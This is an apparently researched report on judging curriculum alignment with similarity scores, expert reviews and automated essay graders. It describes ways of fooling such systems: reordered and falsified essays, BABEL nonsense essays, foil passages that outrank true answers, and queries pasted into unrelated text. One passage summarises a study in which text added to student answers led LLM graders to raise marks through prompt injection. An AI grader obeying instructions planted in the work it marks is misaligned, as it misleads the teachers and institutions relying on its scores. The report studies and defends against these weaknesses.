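The figures here come from a draft of Polikoff's *How well aligned are textbooks to the Common Core Standards in mathematics?* (final version 2015), as reported in THE Journal's *Florida Textbooks not Aligned to Common Core* (2014). Only 27% to 38% of the books' content was in exact proportional agreement with the standards. The looser measure gave 63% to 79% with the standards as the reference and 70% to 76% with the books as the reference.

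The two looser measures ranked the books in nearly opposite orders. A thick book can cover most of the standards because it includes a bit of everything, while a thinner one may stay within the standards but omit more of them. Cosine similarity is the same whichever text is the reference, so it can't distinguish extra material from missing standards.

About half of the misalignment came from topics and half from cognitive demand. In the three Common Core editions and the Saxon book, memorisation and procedures made up 88% to 93% of the content, compared with 60% of the standards. Between 7% and 12% of the books' content required students to demonstrate understanding, compared with almost a third of the standards. The two highest levels of cognitive demand made up 11% of the standards and essentially none of the books' content.

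With these shares, even a book whose topics matched the standards perfectly could have scored at most about 0.67 to 0.72 on the index. Memorisation and procedures could have contributed up to 0.60, and understanding another 0.07 to 0.12. An embedding score might well miss this problem, because a page of fraction drills uses much the same words as a page of exercises in explaining why the method works.

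Polikoff also compared the new editions with the old ones and found them about 60% to 70% identical, according to Herold (2014) in *Boasts About Textbooks Aligned to Common Core a 'Sham,' Say Researchers*. Overlap alone doesn't show poor alignment, since fourth-grade arithmetic doesn't change much from one set of standards to the next. But Polikoff told education journalists that the new editions kept almost everything from the Florida versions, so publishers seem to have added material for the new standards without removing much of the old. He estimated that 15% to 20% of the content was not tied to the standards for the grade, and that most of the books still missed 10% to 15% of what the standards contain. These gaps are smaller than the ones the indices imply, possibly because his estimates count topics and ignore demand.

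### Schmidt's review and the publishers' reply

William Schmidt, a professor of statistics and education at Michigan State University, was harsher at the same event in February 2014. He called the publishers' claims a "sham" and said that some books sold as aligned were the same as the old ones "page by page, paragraph by paragraph". Accounts differ on the size of his sample. Iasevoli, a journalist who covered the session, gives 50 textbooks, Herold gives 40 to 50, and Herold and Molnar give about 700 from 35 series. The smaller figures may refer to the books that claimed alignment. None of the three accounts gives the number of unchanged books, so Schmidt's remarks are weaker evidence than Polikoff's percentages.

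Schmidt found that several popular textbook series allowed only half the time that experts thought fourth-grade classes needed for fractions. Each series could list fractions in its table of contents, so a check for the topic would have passed them all.

Publishers objected that the researchers had studied the wrong books. Lisa Carmona of McGraw-Hill pointed out that some of Polikoff's findings concerned supplements from 2012, which the company had written to extend the life of a 2009 programme and had since replaced, along with the programme, with *My Math*, a series made for the Common Core. Larry Singer of Pearson said that some of the books were an immediate reaction to the new standards and that schools now had more choice. The objection has some merit, because a later review found *My Math* aligned in fourth grade. But schools were still using the older books, which were also labelled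 as aligned on their covers.

Jay Diskey of the Association of American Publishers said that publishers often hired the standards' designers as consultants, and that California had approved 30 Common Core mathematics programmes after an exhaustive review. Neither fact gives much indication of what share of a given book is drill.

### The first EdReports reviews

EdReports, a nonprofit founded in 2014, set out to review school teaching materials the way *Consumer Reports* reviews household products. Its first round covered 20 mathematics series for kindergarten to eighth grade. Forty-six reviewers, half of them practising teachers, worked in teams of four over several months. They reviewed the books individually and met weekly by video to agree on scores.

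The review had three stages, called gateways. The team first judged a book's focus and coherence, meaning whether it kept to the mathematics of its grade and presented it in a logical order. If the book passed, the team judged its rigour, and if it passed that stage too, its usability.

Loewus (2015) reported in *Most Math Curricula Found to Be Out of Sync With Common Core* that 17 of the 20 series fell short of the alignment criteria. Only *Eureka Math*, which its publisher had written from scratch for the new standards, was aligned in every grade. *My Math* was aligned in fourth and fifth grade, partly aligned in first and second, and not aligned in kindergarten. A label that covers a whole series can therefore be accurate for only some of its grades.

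The reviews drew strong objections, and not only from textbook publishers. The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics and its counterpart for mathematics supervisors published an open letter, *Concerns Regarding the Use of EdReports Mathematics Materials Reviews* (2015). They calculated that only 11 of the 87 grade-level books had received a full review, because the process stopped at the first gateway a book failed. They also disputed the definition of alignment. EdReports wanted books to spend 65% to 85% of class time on what it called the major work of the grade. That category excluded geometry up to fifth grade, among other topics, so a book that gave fuller attention to all the standards could fail.

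The letter also listed clear mistakes. One review marked a book down for including lines that don't go through the origin, because "Lines in Grade 7 should go through the origin." The standard requires students to decide whether a graph is a straight line through the origin, so they need to see lines that don't go through it.

Another complaint was that reviewers had spent too little time on the materials. Agile Mind, a mostly digital curriculum, records logins. Philip Uri Treisman, whose centre at the University of Texas helped develop it, said that two of the four reviewers had spent little or no time logged in, depending on the grade. He also said that less than 23% of the content had been viewed for an hour or more by more than one reviewer, and that some units had received under ten minutes. Eric Hirsch, the director of EdReports, replied that some logins had not worked and that teams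 had looked at the material together on a projector, which the records would miss (Loewus, 2015, *Review of Math Programs Comes Under Fire*). He added that ten minutes might be enough to judge whether a unit covered the major work of the grade. That is plausible for topics, but ten minutes is not enough to check whether the explanations are correct or how demanding the exercises are.

### What EdReports changed

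In June 2015, EdReports announced that books that only partly met its first gateway would go on to the second, including 13 it had already reviewed. It also promised to re-review 46 books that had lost points for testing students on material from later grades. Reviewers would record how often a book did this, whether it made mathematical sense, and how much teaching time was connected to it. EdReports kept the gateways. The president of the teachers' council told Loewus (2015), in *EdReports Makes Changes to Textbook Review Process*, that she welcomed the changes but was disappointed that they did not go further.

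Loewus (2015) reports in *EdReports Revises Curriculum Ratings, Some Publishers' Scores Improve* that by October, three series had better alignment scores in at least one grade. In one of them, *Connected Math*, the eighth-grade book went from not meeting expectations to meeting them. The improvements followed changes to the review process, not new editions of the books, so a label of "aligned" or "not aligned" depends partly on the rules the experts follow. The results of validating a similarity score against such labels would also depend partly on those rules.

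EdReports also published the guides its reviewers use to collect evidence. They were meant for teachers, but publishers can read them too, and the writers of the standards had already issued criteria for publishers in 2012. In a later note on revisions to its tools, EdReports wrote that only 1 of the 19 programmes it reviewed in 2015 had met expectations for alignment and that schools now had more aligned programmes to choose from. Some of that change may come from publishers learning what reviewers look for. But a publisher has to change the material itself to satisfy a reviewer who reads every page. It might move a test question to a later grade or add lessons on fractions, and the standards were meant to bring about many such changes.

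### How far reviewers agree

There is little evidence on how often two reviewers working independently would reach the same verdict on a textbook. Polikoff, Zhou and Campbell note that most procedures for analysing textbook content have little or no evidence of validity or reliability, with the Surveys of Enacted Curriculum as an exception. Lombardi, Seburn and colleagues (2010), in *A generalizability investigation of cognitive demand and rigor ratings*, similarly say that studies comparing tests with standards often ignore rater reliability or handle it badly.

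EdReports asks its teams to reach a consensus, so readers can't tell from a final score how far apart the reviewers were at first. One reviewer in the first round recalled weeks when her team could not agree and put off the decision until it had found more evidence. The process is thorough, and discussion probably corrects some mistakes. According to EdReports' *Our Process*, which describes a later version of the process, each reviewer spends at least five to ten hours a week on the work for four to six months. But because the four reviewers on a team talk until they agree, their score should be counted as a single judgement.

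Review bodies disagreed openly. California, Georgia, West Virginia and Utah had approved courses from the publisher Edgenuity, whose materials EdReports found not aligned. *Everyday Mathematics Authors Respond to EdReports* described a later review of the series as full of errors and misjudgements. The series' developers had an obvious interest in saying so, but the teachers' associations had found errors as well. Still, Polikoff, Schmidt and EdReports used different methods and all concluded that many claims of alignment were unfounded.

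### Whether the choice of book affected learning

If alignment matters for learning, students with better-aligned books should learn more, other things being equal. *Learning by the Book* (Blazar, Heller and colleagues, 2019) examined whether students' gains depended on their mathematics textbook, using data from more than 6,000 schools in six states. The study used fourth- and fifth-grade scores from the first three years of tests written for the Common Core. For each school, it estimated how much students gained in a year compared with students elsewhere who had similar earlier scores and backgrounds.

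The study found little evidence that the choice of textbook affected student scores. Across five of the states combined, the estimated spread of textbook effects was zero. In California it was 0.027 standard deviations of student scores, so moving from an average book to one near the top would raise scores by about 0.05 standard deviations. Even that may be too high, because California's mathematics books also appeared to affect English scores, which they shouldn't.

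In some of the study's early models, schools using books that EdReports' expert reviewers rated highly gained 0.02 standard deviations more than other schools, but the difference did not persist when the researchers changed the model. For comparison, they estimated the advantage of an experienced teacher over a novice at roughly 0.08.

The study could have missed small effects. In simulations, the method usually detected a single book's advantage of 0.05 standard deviations over the rest if the book had well over 5% of the market, but it usually missed an advantage of 0.03 or less. The schools also chose their own books, so unmeasured differences between schools could have hidden an effect. An earlier randomised trial in first and second grade, which Blazar and colleagues discuss, found much larger gaps in second grade, up to 0.17 standard deviations between two textbooks. However, those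 books came out before the Common Core, and shared standards may since have made textbooks more alike.

How teachers use a book probably matters too. Of the teachers surveyed, 93% used the official book in more than half of their lessons, but only 7% used it exclusively. About a quarter used material from the internet in more than half of their lessons. If the book left something out, many teachers could fill the gap themselves. If they did, the differences between books should have been larger in schools that relied on them more. The 2019 report found no sign of this. The journal version, *Curriculum Reform in the Common Core Era* (2020), found somewhat more variation among schools with greater exposure to a book, but the differences were again small.

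Expert alignment is therefore a proxy for learning, and perhaps a weak one in ordinary classrooms. A similarity score validated against expert labels is one step further removed from learning. The choice of text seemed to matter much more in Molavi and colleagues' experiment than in ordinary classrooms, perhaps partly because the learners had only a text and ten minutes, with no teacher to make up for the text's faults.

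### Lessons sold online and written by AI

Teachers can now get lessons from many sources that no review panel has checked. Aguilar, Silver and Polikoff (2022) analysed 500,000 lesson descriptions on Teachers Pay Teachers, a website where teachers sell materials to each other, and found a lack of Common Core alignment. Sellers write these descriptions themselves, so the result reflects what they advertise more than what the lessons teach.

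AI-generated lessons make it even easier to claim alignment, because a language model can copy a standard into a lesson plan's objectives whatever the activities require. The 2025 evaluation of AI-generated physics lesson plans scored those objectives, so it measured the part of the plan that is easiest to match. Coding the activities by topic and cognitive demand, as Polikoff did with the Florida textbooks, would be a much harder test, and coding only every fifth item would reduce the work.

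## Essays graded by similarity to essays already marked

In the late 1990s, Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at the University of Colorado, and his colleagues built a program that graded student essays by comparing them with essays that people had already marked, an early use of semantic similarity in place of an expert reader. Landauer told Education Week (1998) that the program agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. He and his colleagues sold it as the Intelligent Essay Assessor. In 2003, Pearson, which scored more than 40 million achievement tests a year, announced that it would begin grading essays by computer, and it licensed the program for practice exams. People still graded the essays that decided students' futures then, according to Johnson (2003), in *Emerging Technology*.

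Critics began trying to fool essay-grading software almost as soon as it appeared, so there is more evidence about essays written to score well than about teaching resources written to do so.

### Latent semantic analysis

The program relied on latent semantic analysis, a forerunner of today's text embeddings. It starts with a table of word counts, in which each row is a word and each column is a passage from a collection of texts. A weighting step gives informative words more influence. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique in linear algebra, then rewrites the table X as a product of three others:

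X = W S C′

W describes the words, C′ describes the passages, and S lists how much each dimension contributes. Keeping only the few hundred dimensions that contribute most makes the product an approximation of the table, the closest possible with that many dimensions. Words that occur in similar passages have to share dimensions, so they get similar vectors even if they never occur together.

Landauer, Laham and colleagues (1997), in *How Well Can Passage Meaning be Derived without Using Word Order*, show the effect on nine technical report titles, five about people using computers and four about the mathematics of graphs. One title mentions a "human machine interface" and another "user perceived response time". They share no content words, and their columns in the original table have a correlation of −0.33, which rises to 0.85 after compression to two dimensions.

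Latent semantic analysis represents a passage as the average of the vectors of its words. Unlike a modern embedding model, it gives a word the same vector wherever the word appears, so rearranging the words of an essay does not change the essay's vector.

### Marks from the nearest essays

In the 1997 study, 94 undergraduates each wrote about 250 words on the human heart. Two professional readers from Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, marked every essay from 1 to 5 for how much the student knew and correctly conveyed. The program built its vector space from 27 encyclopedia articles about the heart and circulation. For each essay, it found the ten most similar other essays and averaged their marks, giving more weight to the more similar ones.

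With three neighbours instead of ten, the calculation might look like this. If the nearest essays have cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 with the new one, and marks of 4, 5 and 3, the weighted average is

(0.9 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.7 × 3) / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) = 4.04

Landauer and colleagues added the length of the essay's vector, which cosine similarity ignores, as a second component of the score. They treated this length as a measure of how much relevant information the essay contained.

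They also tried a version that needed no marked essays. They took the cosine between each essay and a section on the heart from a college biology textbook, much as Molavi and colleagues later compared videos with one accepted video. The students had also taken a short-answer test on the same topic, which gave a separate measure of what they knew.

| Correlation of the program's score with | Compared with marked essays | Compared with a textbook section |
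|---|---|---|
| First reader | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Second reader | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Average of the two readers | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Short-answer test | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The two readers' marks correlated at 0.77 with each other, and their average correlated at 0.70 with the short-answer test. So the program predicted the test results better than the readers did, which is good evidence that it measured knowledge in these essays rather than merely imitating the readers' habits.

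The claim that the program agreed with people as well as they agreed with each other is slightly overstated. The program was compared with the average of two readers, which is less noisy than either reader's scores and so easier to agree with. A third reader who correlated at 0.77 with each of the first two would correlate at about 0.82 with their average. The program's 0.77 is a little lower, though still impressive for a method that ignores word order.

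The commercial version reached higher figures, with correlations with human graders of 0.83 for content and up to 0.90 overall (Miller, *Essay Assessment with Latent Semantic Analysis*). The overall figure doesn't show what similarity could do alone, because that version also measured style and mechanics. Its agreement also depended on the graders whose marks it learned from. *Improving Reliability Throughout the Automated Scoring Development Process* (Foltz, Rosenstein and colleagues, 2012), a Pearson study of 87 essay questions, found that two human graders gave exactly the same mark between 43% and 87% of the time, depending on the question. The program generally agreed best with people on the questions where people agreed with each other.

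### Word order and reversed facts

Johnson illustrates the method's main weakness with two sentences, "World War II came after the Great Depression" and "The Great Depression came after World War II". Latent semantic analysis gives them the same vector because they contain the same words, although only the first is true.

Landauer and colleagues knew this, and their study partly tested how much it mattered. They argued that in an essay on a narrow subject, a reader with enough time could probably reconstruct most sentences from their scrambled words. A student who uses the right terms for the heart's chambers and valves usually also knows how blood flows through them. But this is only true if the student learned the terms along with the facts. Miller points out that the method would miss a student who consistently confused left and right when describing the ventricles.

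Tim McGee, who ran a college writing programme, tested the Intelligent Essay Assessor in 2001. McGee recounts in *Taking a Spin on the Intelligent Essay Assessor* that the company's website let visitors submit essays to a demonstration version and provided samples that it had already scored. McGee altered three of the samples.

One essay described the circulation of the blood, step by step, in thirteen sentences. McGee reversed the order of the sentences, and the score did not change. Another essay, on the Great Depression and the New Deal, had the top mark of 5. McGee reversed its claims throughout, so that problems were few instead of many and Roosevelt was a radical who wanted to diminish opportunity, and it still scored 5. In the third, on language loss after a stroke, McGee scrambled words until the diagnosis was nonsense. The content mark fell from 7 to 6 out of 10, but the mechanics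 mark rose by one point and the overall mark stayed at 7. Four years later, the demonstration still gave all three altered essays the same scores.

Three essays submitted to a public demonstration can't show how often the program made such mistakes, or whether the checks in a paid version would have caught them. But the second essay is the most relevant to alignment review, because it reads fluently and stays on topic, and a reader who didn't know the history might accept it. Its high score is not surprising, since words with opposite meanings, such as "expand" and "diminish", tend to appear in similar contexts and so get similar vectors.

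Modern embeddings take account of word order within a segment of text, so McGee's results don't fully apply to them. The result for the reversed essay on the heart still applies, because averaging a transcript's segments discards their order. A lesson with its segments reversed, so that the solution came before the problem, would get the same score.

### Pupils who wrote for the number

McGee was testing the program and was not being graded. Miller describes a related tool, State the Essence, whose users did care about the score. It helped elementary school pupils learn to summarise a text. The tool used latent semantic analysis to compare a pupil's summary with each section of the source, and gave a numerical score for how well it covered the topic. Pupils could revise as often as they liked before handing the summary to a teacher.

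Many pupils became preoccupied with their similarity score and sacrificed good writing to raise it in the easiest ways they could find. Teachers then marked them down heavily for organisation and mechanics. Across trials, the tool's correlation with human marks varied from 0.32 to 0.88. Miller doesn't attribute the low correlations to the pupils' tactics. The tool was not presented as a measure of organisation, and the summaries may have covered the source well. Even so, the pupils started writing for the score without any coaching, because they could see it and resubmit.

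The developers responded with a new version, Summary Street, which replaced the number with a bar for each section of the source to show pupils where their coverage was thin. Pupils used it somewhat better, and on difficult texts teachers gave significantly higher marks to summaries written with it than to those written without it. On easy texts it made no difference. Separate bars also make it harder for a good average to hide an omission, which can happen when a program compares a resource with several outcomes at once.

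### Checks for unusual essays

The Intelligent Essay Assessor used more than similarity to catch bad essays. Miller lists components that flagged essays as nonsensical, copied or paraphrased from other essays, or conspicuously seeded with buzzwords. According to Foltz and colleagues, by 2012 the program checked every essay before scoring it and usually sent an essay to a person if it seemed off-topic, not in English, or highly unusual or creative.

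Foltz and colleagues tested these checks on about 24,000 answers to two questions from a Texas writing exam. The program flagged 1,347 of them, not counting those that were too short. People had graded all the answers, so the researchers could see whether the program did worse on the flagged ones.

| Question | Essays | Exact agreement with people | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Flagged | 53.0% | 96.9% |
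| First | Not flagged | 55.2% | 97.9% |
| Second | Flagged | 58.9% | 96.2% |
| Second | Not flagged | 60.7% | 98.6% |

Foltz and colleagues conclude that the checks are effective at finding essays that the program will score less accurately, but their results support this only weakly. Exact agreement was about two points lower on flagged essays, a gap small enough to be chance. The drop in agreement within one point on the second question is harder to attribute to chance. Even if both differences are real, the program graded most flagged essays about as well as the rest.

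The test also doesn't show whether the checks would catch someone trying to cheat. People graded the Texas students' exam, so few of the students had any reason to write for a program. To measure how many cheating attempts the checks catch, researchers would have to add essays they know were written to fool the program.

### The BABEL generator

Les Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out to show that essay-scoring programs would reward meaningless text. In 2014 he and three undergraduates built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language generator, or BABEL. Given one to three keywords, BABEL produces an essay of about 500 words in mostly grammatical sentences full of long, rare words. One essay includes the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

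BABEL's design drew on published descriptions of e-rater, the ETS scoring program. E-rater measures features of an essay such as grammatical errors, organisation, and the length and rarity of its words, and adds them up with weights chosen to match human marks. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) reports that BABEL essays received high scores from all four programs the team could use. These were e-rater, LightSide, My Access (a classroom version of IntelliMetric) and EASE, which MIT developed for the online course provider edX. The education blog Curmudgucation (2014) reports that an essay on privacy scored 5.4 out of 6, apparently on My Access, with strong marks for "focus and meaning".

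The most detailed results come from an ETS website where people could pay to practise for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. Perelman counts 38 BABEL essays there, of which 16 received the top mark of 6. All but two of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, because he had learned that e-rater favours length and had merged pairs of essays. His count leaves out at least one essay, which he notes in *BABEL Generator* received a 0 and a warning that it was too long to score accurately.

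BABEL does not show that grading by similarity failed, because the Intelligent Essay Assessor was not among the four programs. In 2012 a *New York Times* reporter asked Pearson to give Perelman access to the Assessor. Peter Foltz, the Pearson executive who led the 2012 reliability study, refused, saying Perelman wanted "to show why it doesn't work".

How the program would have scored BABEL essays is therefore unknown. A similarity grader might well have done better on them than e-rater did, because random rare words would probably make an essay's vector less similar to those of good essays on the topic. McGee's scrambled essay, unlike BABEL essays, kept most of the original vocabulary.

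Developers had chosen e-rater's weights to match human marks on real students' essays, and on those essays the match was good. When students write in earnest, long essays with a wide vocabulary do tend to be better. More generally, BABEL shows that ETS could infer almost nothing from that relationship about essays produced with the length and vocabulary but without the thought.

### ETS's replies

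ETS had been looking for such weaknesses itself. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) review several earlier experiments in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. In 2001, experts in writing and language technology tried to write essays that e-rater would score too high or too low. Getting scores that were too high was easier, and repeating the same paragraphs was enough to do it. A 2014 experiment replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of the scores didn't change. Using one tactic sparingly therefore had little effect on most essays, whereas BABEL applied several tactics to every sentence.

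Another 2014 study is closer to the problem of resources that repeat their outcomes. Researchers lengthened short answers, added words from the question, or added general academic words, then ran the answers through three open-source scoring programs. Some of these simple changes affected scores significantly, but the effects varied greatly between programs. They concluded that nobody could predict a program's weaknesses from its design alone.

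To deal with BABEL, Cahill and colleagues used it to generate more than 100,000 nonsense essays. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 out of 6 and flagged none. A 2016 version lowered many scores, but almost all the essays for one English test, in which students compare two sources, still received 5s.

Cahill and colleagues then trained a classifier on e-rater's measurements to tell BABEL essays from real ones. It correctly labelled all 41,260 essays in a test set. When they ran it on 434,656 essays from real exams, it flagged fewer than 100, and human graders had given all but one of those the lowest mark or no mark, so the detector did almost no harm to honest students. ETS received a patent on the method in December 2023, with the same title as the paper and with Cahill and colleagues as the inventors.

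The perfect result is less impressive than it sounds because BABEL essays were easy to recognise. Their vocabulary was so odd that their scores on one e-rater measure didn't overlap with those of real essays at all. Perelman replied that the detector solved a problem that did not exist, because no student can run BABEL in an exam room. But students can memorise rare words and pad their paragraphs, and he expected the detector to miss essays written that way. Cahill and colleagues largely agree about the detector's limits. They call BABEL an extreme example and expect essays that mix some nonsense with reasonable text to be harder to spot.

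They also tried a more general check, which averages the cosine similarity between all pairs of content words in an essay. Depending on the task, the average was 0.092 to 0.096 for BABEL essays and 0.103 to 0.135 for real ones. The two groups hardly overlapped on four of the five tasks, but they overlapped a good deal on the task with two sources. The check measures whether an essay's words are related in meaning, so it would catch word salad but not McGee's false history of the New Deal, which uses related words throughout.

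### Essays written in good faith

Makers of these programs argued that critics were testing the programs unfairly. According to McGee, ETS representatives admitted that someone could write an essay to trick the machine, but said a fair test should use essays like those real students submit, which they called "good faith efforts". Cahill and colleagues use the same phrase for their real exam essays, and Foltz and colleagues refer to good-faith and bad-faith essays.

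This is defensible because a testing company needs to know how accurate its program is for the people who will take the test, and very few of them submit gibberish. ETS also didn't rely on the program alone in its most important exams. On the GRE, a person scored each essay too and would have failed a BABEL essay. If that person's score disagreed with the program's, a second person graded the essay.

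Students' good faith depends on what they know about the grader and what they can gain. Salon's *Essay questions* (1999) includes a warning that students who know a machine is grading them "will learn to write for the formula". Coaching schools have a commercial reason to find the formula for them. On one GRE essay, e-rater scored students in mainland China more than half a point higher on average than human graders did, and ETS's researchers suspected that coaching was the reason. Collecting more essays from before the coaching started would not have revealed the problem.

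Removing the human grader saves the most money, but it makes the assumption matter much more because nobody would notice that an essay is nonsense. Schools that choose resources by similarity score would face the same trade-off, although a publisher can spend months on one text, while a student has about half an hour.

### Large language models as graders

Newer grading systems use large language models (LLMs), which take an answer and a marking scheme and return a mark. Unlike latent semantic analysis, an LLM can follow an argument and detect a reversed fact. But it can also follow instructions contained in the answer, a problem known as prompt injection.

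Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important** You should give me full credits!*, tested this with 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, and 100 real student answers to each. They added misleading text to the answers without changing the students' own words. The same added text had to work on many questions, because students don't know the questions or the marking scheme before an exam. Some of it was written by hand, some came from another language model that revised its attempts according to the marks they received, and some imitated examples of graded work.

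Averaged over five LLM graders, 56.9% of the attempts raised the mark, counting any increase, however small. The rate varied widely between graders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a higher mark less than 10% of the time for the first two kinds of text, but was much more vulnerable to the imitation examples. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, raised its mark every time for the handwritten kind, by an average of 40% to 83% of the scale depending on the set of questions.

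Li and colleagues then tried two defences. Adding a warning to the grader's instructions changed the marks of ordinary answers by less than 1%, but attempts still succeeded more than 30% of the time for most models. Screening answers with a separate program before grading worked better. With the best screening program, the success rate fell to between 15% and 23% for the imitation examples and was mostly below 10% for the other two kinds. These figures assume the system can recover the honest mark for every answer the screen catches, which would take extra work in practice.

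An embedding model doesn't follow instructions, so this trick would not work on a similarity score in the same way. Replacing the score with an LLM judge of student work, teaching resources or search relevance might catch the false history essay but let in a different kind of manipulation. The added text in these experiments would look strange to anyone who read the answer. Li and colleagues did not test whether rewording a weak answer to echo the marking scheme raises its mark. Such rewording would be harder for a screening program or a person to notice.

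## Retrieval models tested on passages that repeat the query

Many search systems rank passages with the same kind of similarity score that researchers have proposed for alignment review. A retriever embeds the user's query and every passage in a collection, then returns the passages whose vectors are most similar to the query's. A passage that repeats the query without answering it resembles a lesson that restates its outcomes without teaching them. Researchers have added many such passages to search collections and recorded where they rank.

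The comparison is limited because one sentence can answer a typical search query, while an outcome may take a whole lesson to teach, and the passages are usually only a few sentences long. But checking whether a passage contains an answer is easy, so these experiments can separate the effect of wording from the effect of content. The studies of videos and textbooks couldn't do this.

### Changing one thing at a time

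Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, used Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked individual facts and the sentences that state them. They turned each fact into a query, such as "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?", so they knew which sentence answered it. Each test used 250 queries with two passages per query. In four of the tests, both passages contained the answer and differed only in something that should not matter.

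| Property | First passage | Second passage |
|---|---|---|
| Literal match | Uses the same form of the name as the query | Uses another form of the name |
| Position | Gives the answer at the beginning | Gives the answer at the end |
| Brevity | Contains only the sentence with the answer | Adds the rest of the article |
| Repetition | Mentions the subject in two further sentences | Has two further sentences that don't mention it |

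Fayyaz and colleagues tested six retrievers from 2021 to 2023 and found that brevity, literal match and position had larger effects than repetition. On average, the retrievers favoured the first passage in every test.

For Dragon+, one of the stronger retrievers, the literal-match test on queries with short names gave a t-statistic of 16.62, which is the average difference in score divided by its standard error. With 250 pairs, dividing the t-statistic by √250, or about 15.8, gives an average difference of 1.05 standard deviations. If the differences follow a bell curve, the passage with the matching name scored higher in about 85% of the pairs. Similarly, a lesson that says "average" throughout might get a lower similarity score with an outcome about the "arithmetic mean".

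Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, found that retrievers built on large language models handled misspelled queries better than older models did. However, replacing words in the query with synonyms still caused problems for every family of models.

A fifth test by Fayyaz and colleagues checked whether containing the answer affected a passage's score. Both passages opened with a sentence about the subject of the query, but only one of those sentences gave the answer. The better retrievers tended to score the passage with the answer higher. The original Contriever, which its developers trained without labelled queries, tended to score the other passage higher. Most of these models can therefore detect an answer when everything else is equal, but the effect was often weaker than the effects of brevity, position and literal match.

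### A foil against the answer

Fayyaz and colleagues then combined several of these properties in a foil, a passage that matches the query closely but does not answer it. They compared it with a passage that contains the answer among unrelated sentences. Here is the pair for the query about the publisher of *Assassin's Creed Unity*.

| | Foil | Passage with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | The title of the game, twice | Four sentences about Isa, a town in Nigeria |
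| Middle | "Assassin's Creed Unity received mixed reviews upon its release." | A sentence that names Ubisoft as the publisher |
| End | Nothing more | The same four sentences about Isa |

The six retrievers scored the passage with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 2.4% of the 250 pairs, while guessing would have been right in half of them. Fayyaz and colleagues also tested ReasonIR-8B, a much larger retriever from 2025 trained for queries that require reasoning, and it was right in 8.0% of the pairs.

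These retrievers work reasonably well on ordinary text. On a standard set of real questions, Dragon+ placed about three quarters of the relevant passages in its top ten, out of a collection of 2.7 million. But when it had to choose between the answer and the foil, it chose the answer only 1.2% of the time. A validation study on ordinary questions would not have revealed this failure.

The test is harsh, however, and less directly relevant to alignment review than one might think from the percentages. The passage with the answer is mostly about a Nigerian town. A reviewer using the rules that Molavi and colleagues' experts applied would reject both passages, the foil because it leaves out the outcome and the other because it contains so much unrelated material. The ranking is therefore not clearly wrong by that standard. The foil's high score should still worry a school, because a pass mark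 low enough to admit ordinary lessons might admit the foil too.

Fayyaz and colleagues also made a more harmful variant of the foil by adding a sentence that named the wrong publisher, Electronic Arts, in otherwise correct wording. Five of the six retrievers preferred this false passage to the true one in every pair, and the sixth did so in 98.8% of pairs. GPT-4o models given such passages as reference material answered less accurately than with no passage.

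### Why pooling favours the foil

Pooling compresses a passage into one vector. Contriever does this by taking the mean of the vectors of all the tokens. If the retriever then uses the dot product with the query vector q, the score of a passage is exactly the average of its tokens' scores:

q · (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n = (q · v₁ + q · v₂ + … + q · vₙ) / n

Suppose that the sentence naming Ubisoft would score 0.80 alone, that each sentence about Isa would score 0.05, and that each of the three parts of the foil would score 0.70. If all the parts have the same number of tokens, the foil scores 0.70. The passage with the answer scores

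(0.80 + 8 × 0.05) / 9 = 0.13

The passage containing the answer has the best sentence but loses by a wide margin, because that sentence is averaged with eight others. Fayyaz and colleagues call this a "pollution effect". Cosine similarity also dilutes the answer, although less severely when the embeddings of the unrelated sentences point in different directions.

The same averaging explains two of the separate effects. A shorter passage scores higher because it has less text to dilute the matching sentence, and another mention of the subject raises the score if that mention scores above the passage's current average. Averaging doesn't explain the preference for early answers, since it weights every position equally. Fayyaz and colleagues cite earlier research that traced that preference to how developers train these models.

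Pooling can't fully explain the foil either. Four of the six retrievers use the vector of one special token at the start of the text instead of a mean. The model computes that vector from the entire passage, so it could in principle learn to give the answer more weight. ColBERT, an older design, keeps a separate vector for every token instead of pooling, but it preferred the answer in only 7.6% of the pairs. The foil also benefits from naming the subject repeatedly. When Fayyaz and colleagues broke down the scores of ordinary retrievers by token, the answer contributed less than the words that matched the subject of the query.

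Dilution has some merit in alignment review, because unrelated material should count against a resource. But a worked example also dilutes the score if its words differ from those of the outcome. An exercise about the price of apples may teach linear equations well and still pull the average away from a statement about linear equations, so a one-paragraph summary of a lesson could easily outrank the lesson. This problem doesn't depend on anyone writing a foil, since 33 of the 60 ordinary retrieval errors that Fayyaz and colleagues examined before designing their tests involved a long document.

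### Copies of the query in unrelated text

The foils name the subject of a query but do not repeat the query. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, pasted real search queries into unrelated text, which was either a random passage or a string of random words. Each altered text was ranked against 8.8 million passages, including good answers to the query.

The table gives the share of attempts in which the altered text ranked first when it began with the query. The five embedding models date from 2022 to 2024.

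| Model | Random passage, one copy | Random passage, three copies | Scrambled words, one copy | Scrambled words, three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | 0.4% | 17.5% | 2.3% | 43.5% |
| BGE-large | 0.0% | 12.0% | 3.5% | 38.6% |
| E5, supervised | 0.0% | 20.4% | 0.4% | 22.7% |
| E5, unsupervised | 6.8% | 14.6% | 20.4% | 47.8% |
| Arctic-base | 0.6% | 16.3% | 1.0% | 30.5% |

One copy of the query rarely had much effect, except with the unsupervised E5 model. With BGE-base, two copies put scrambled words first 28.2% of the time, and three copies put them in the top five 74.6% of the time. Repeating only the query's content words three times worked less well, at 18.4%, so the full wording helped more than the content words alone. The larger BGE model was only slightly more resistant than the smaller one.

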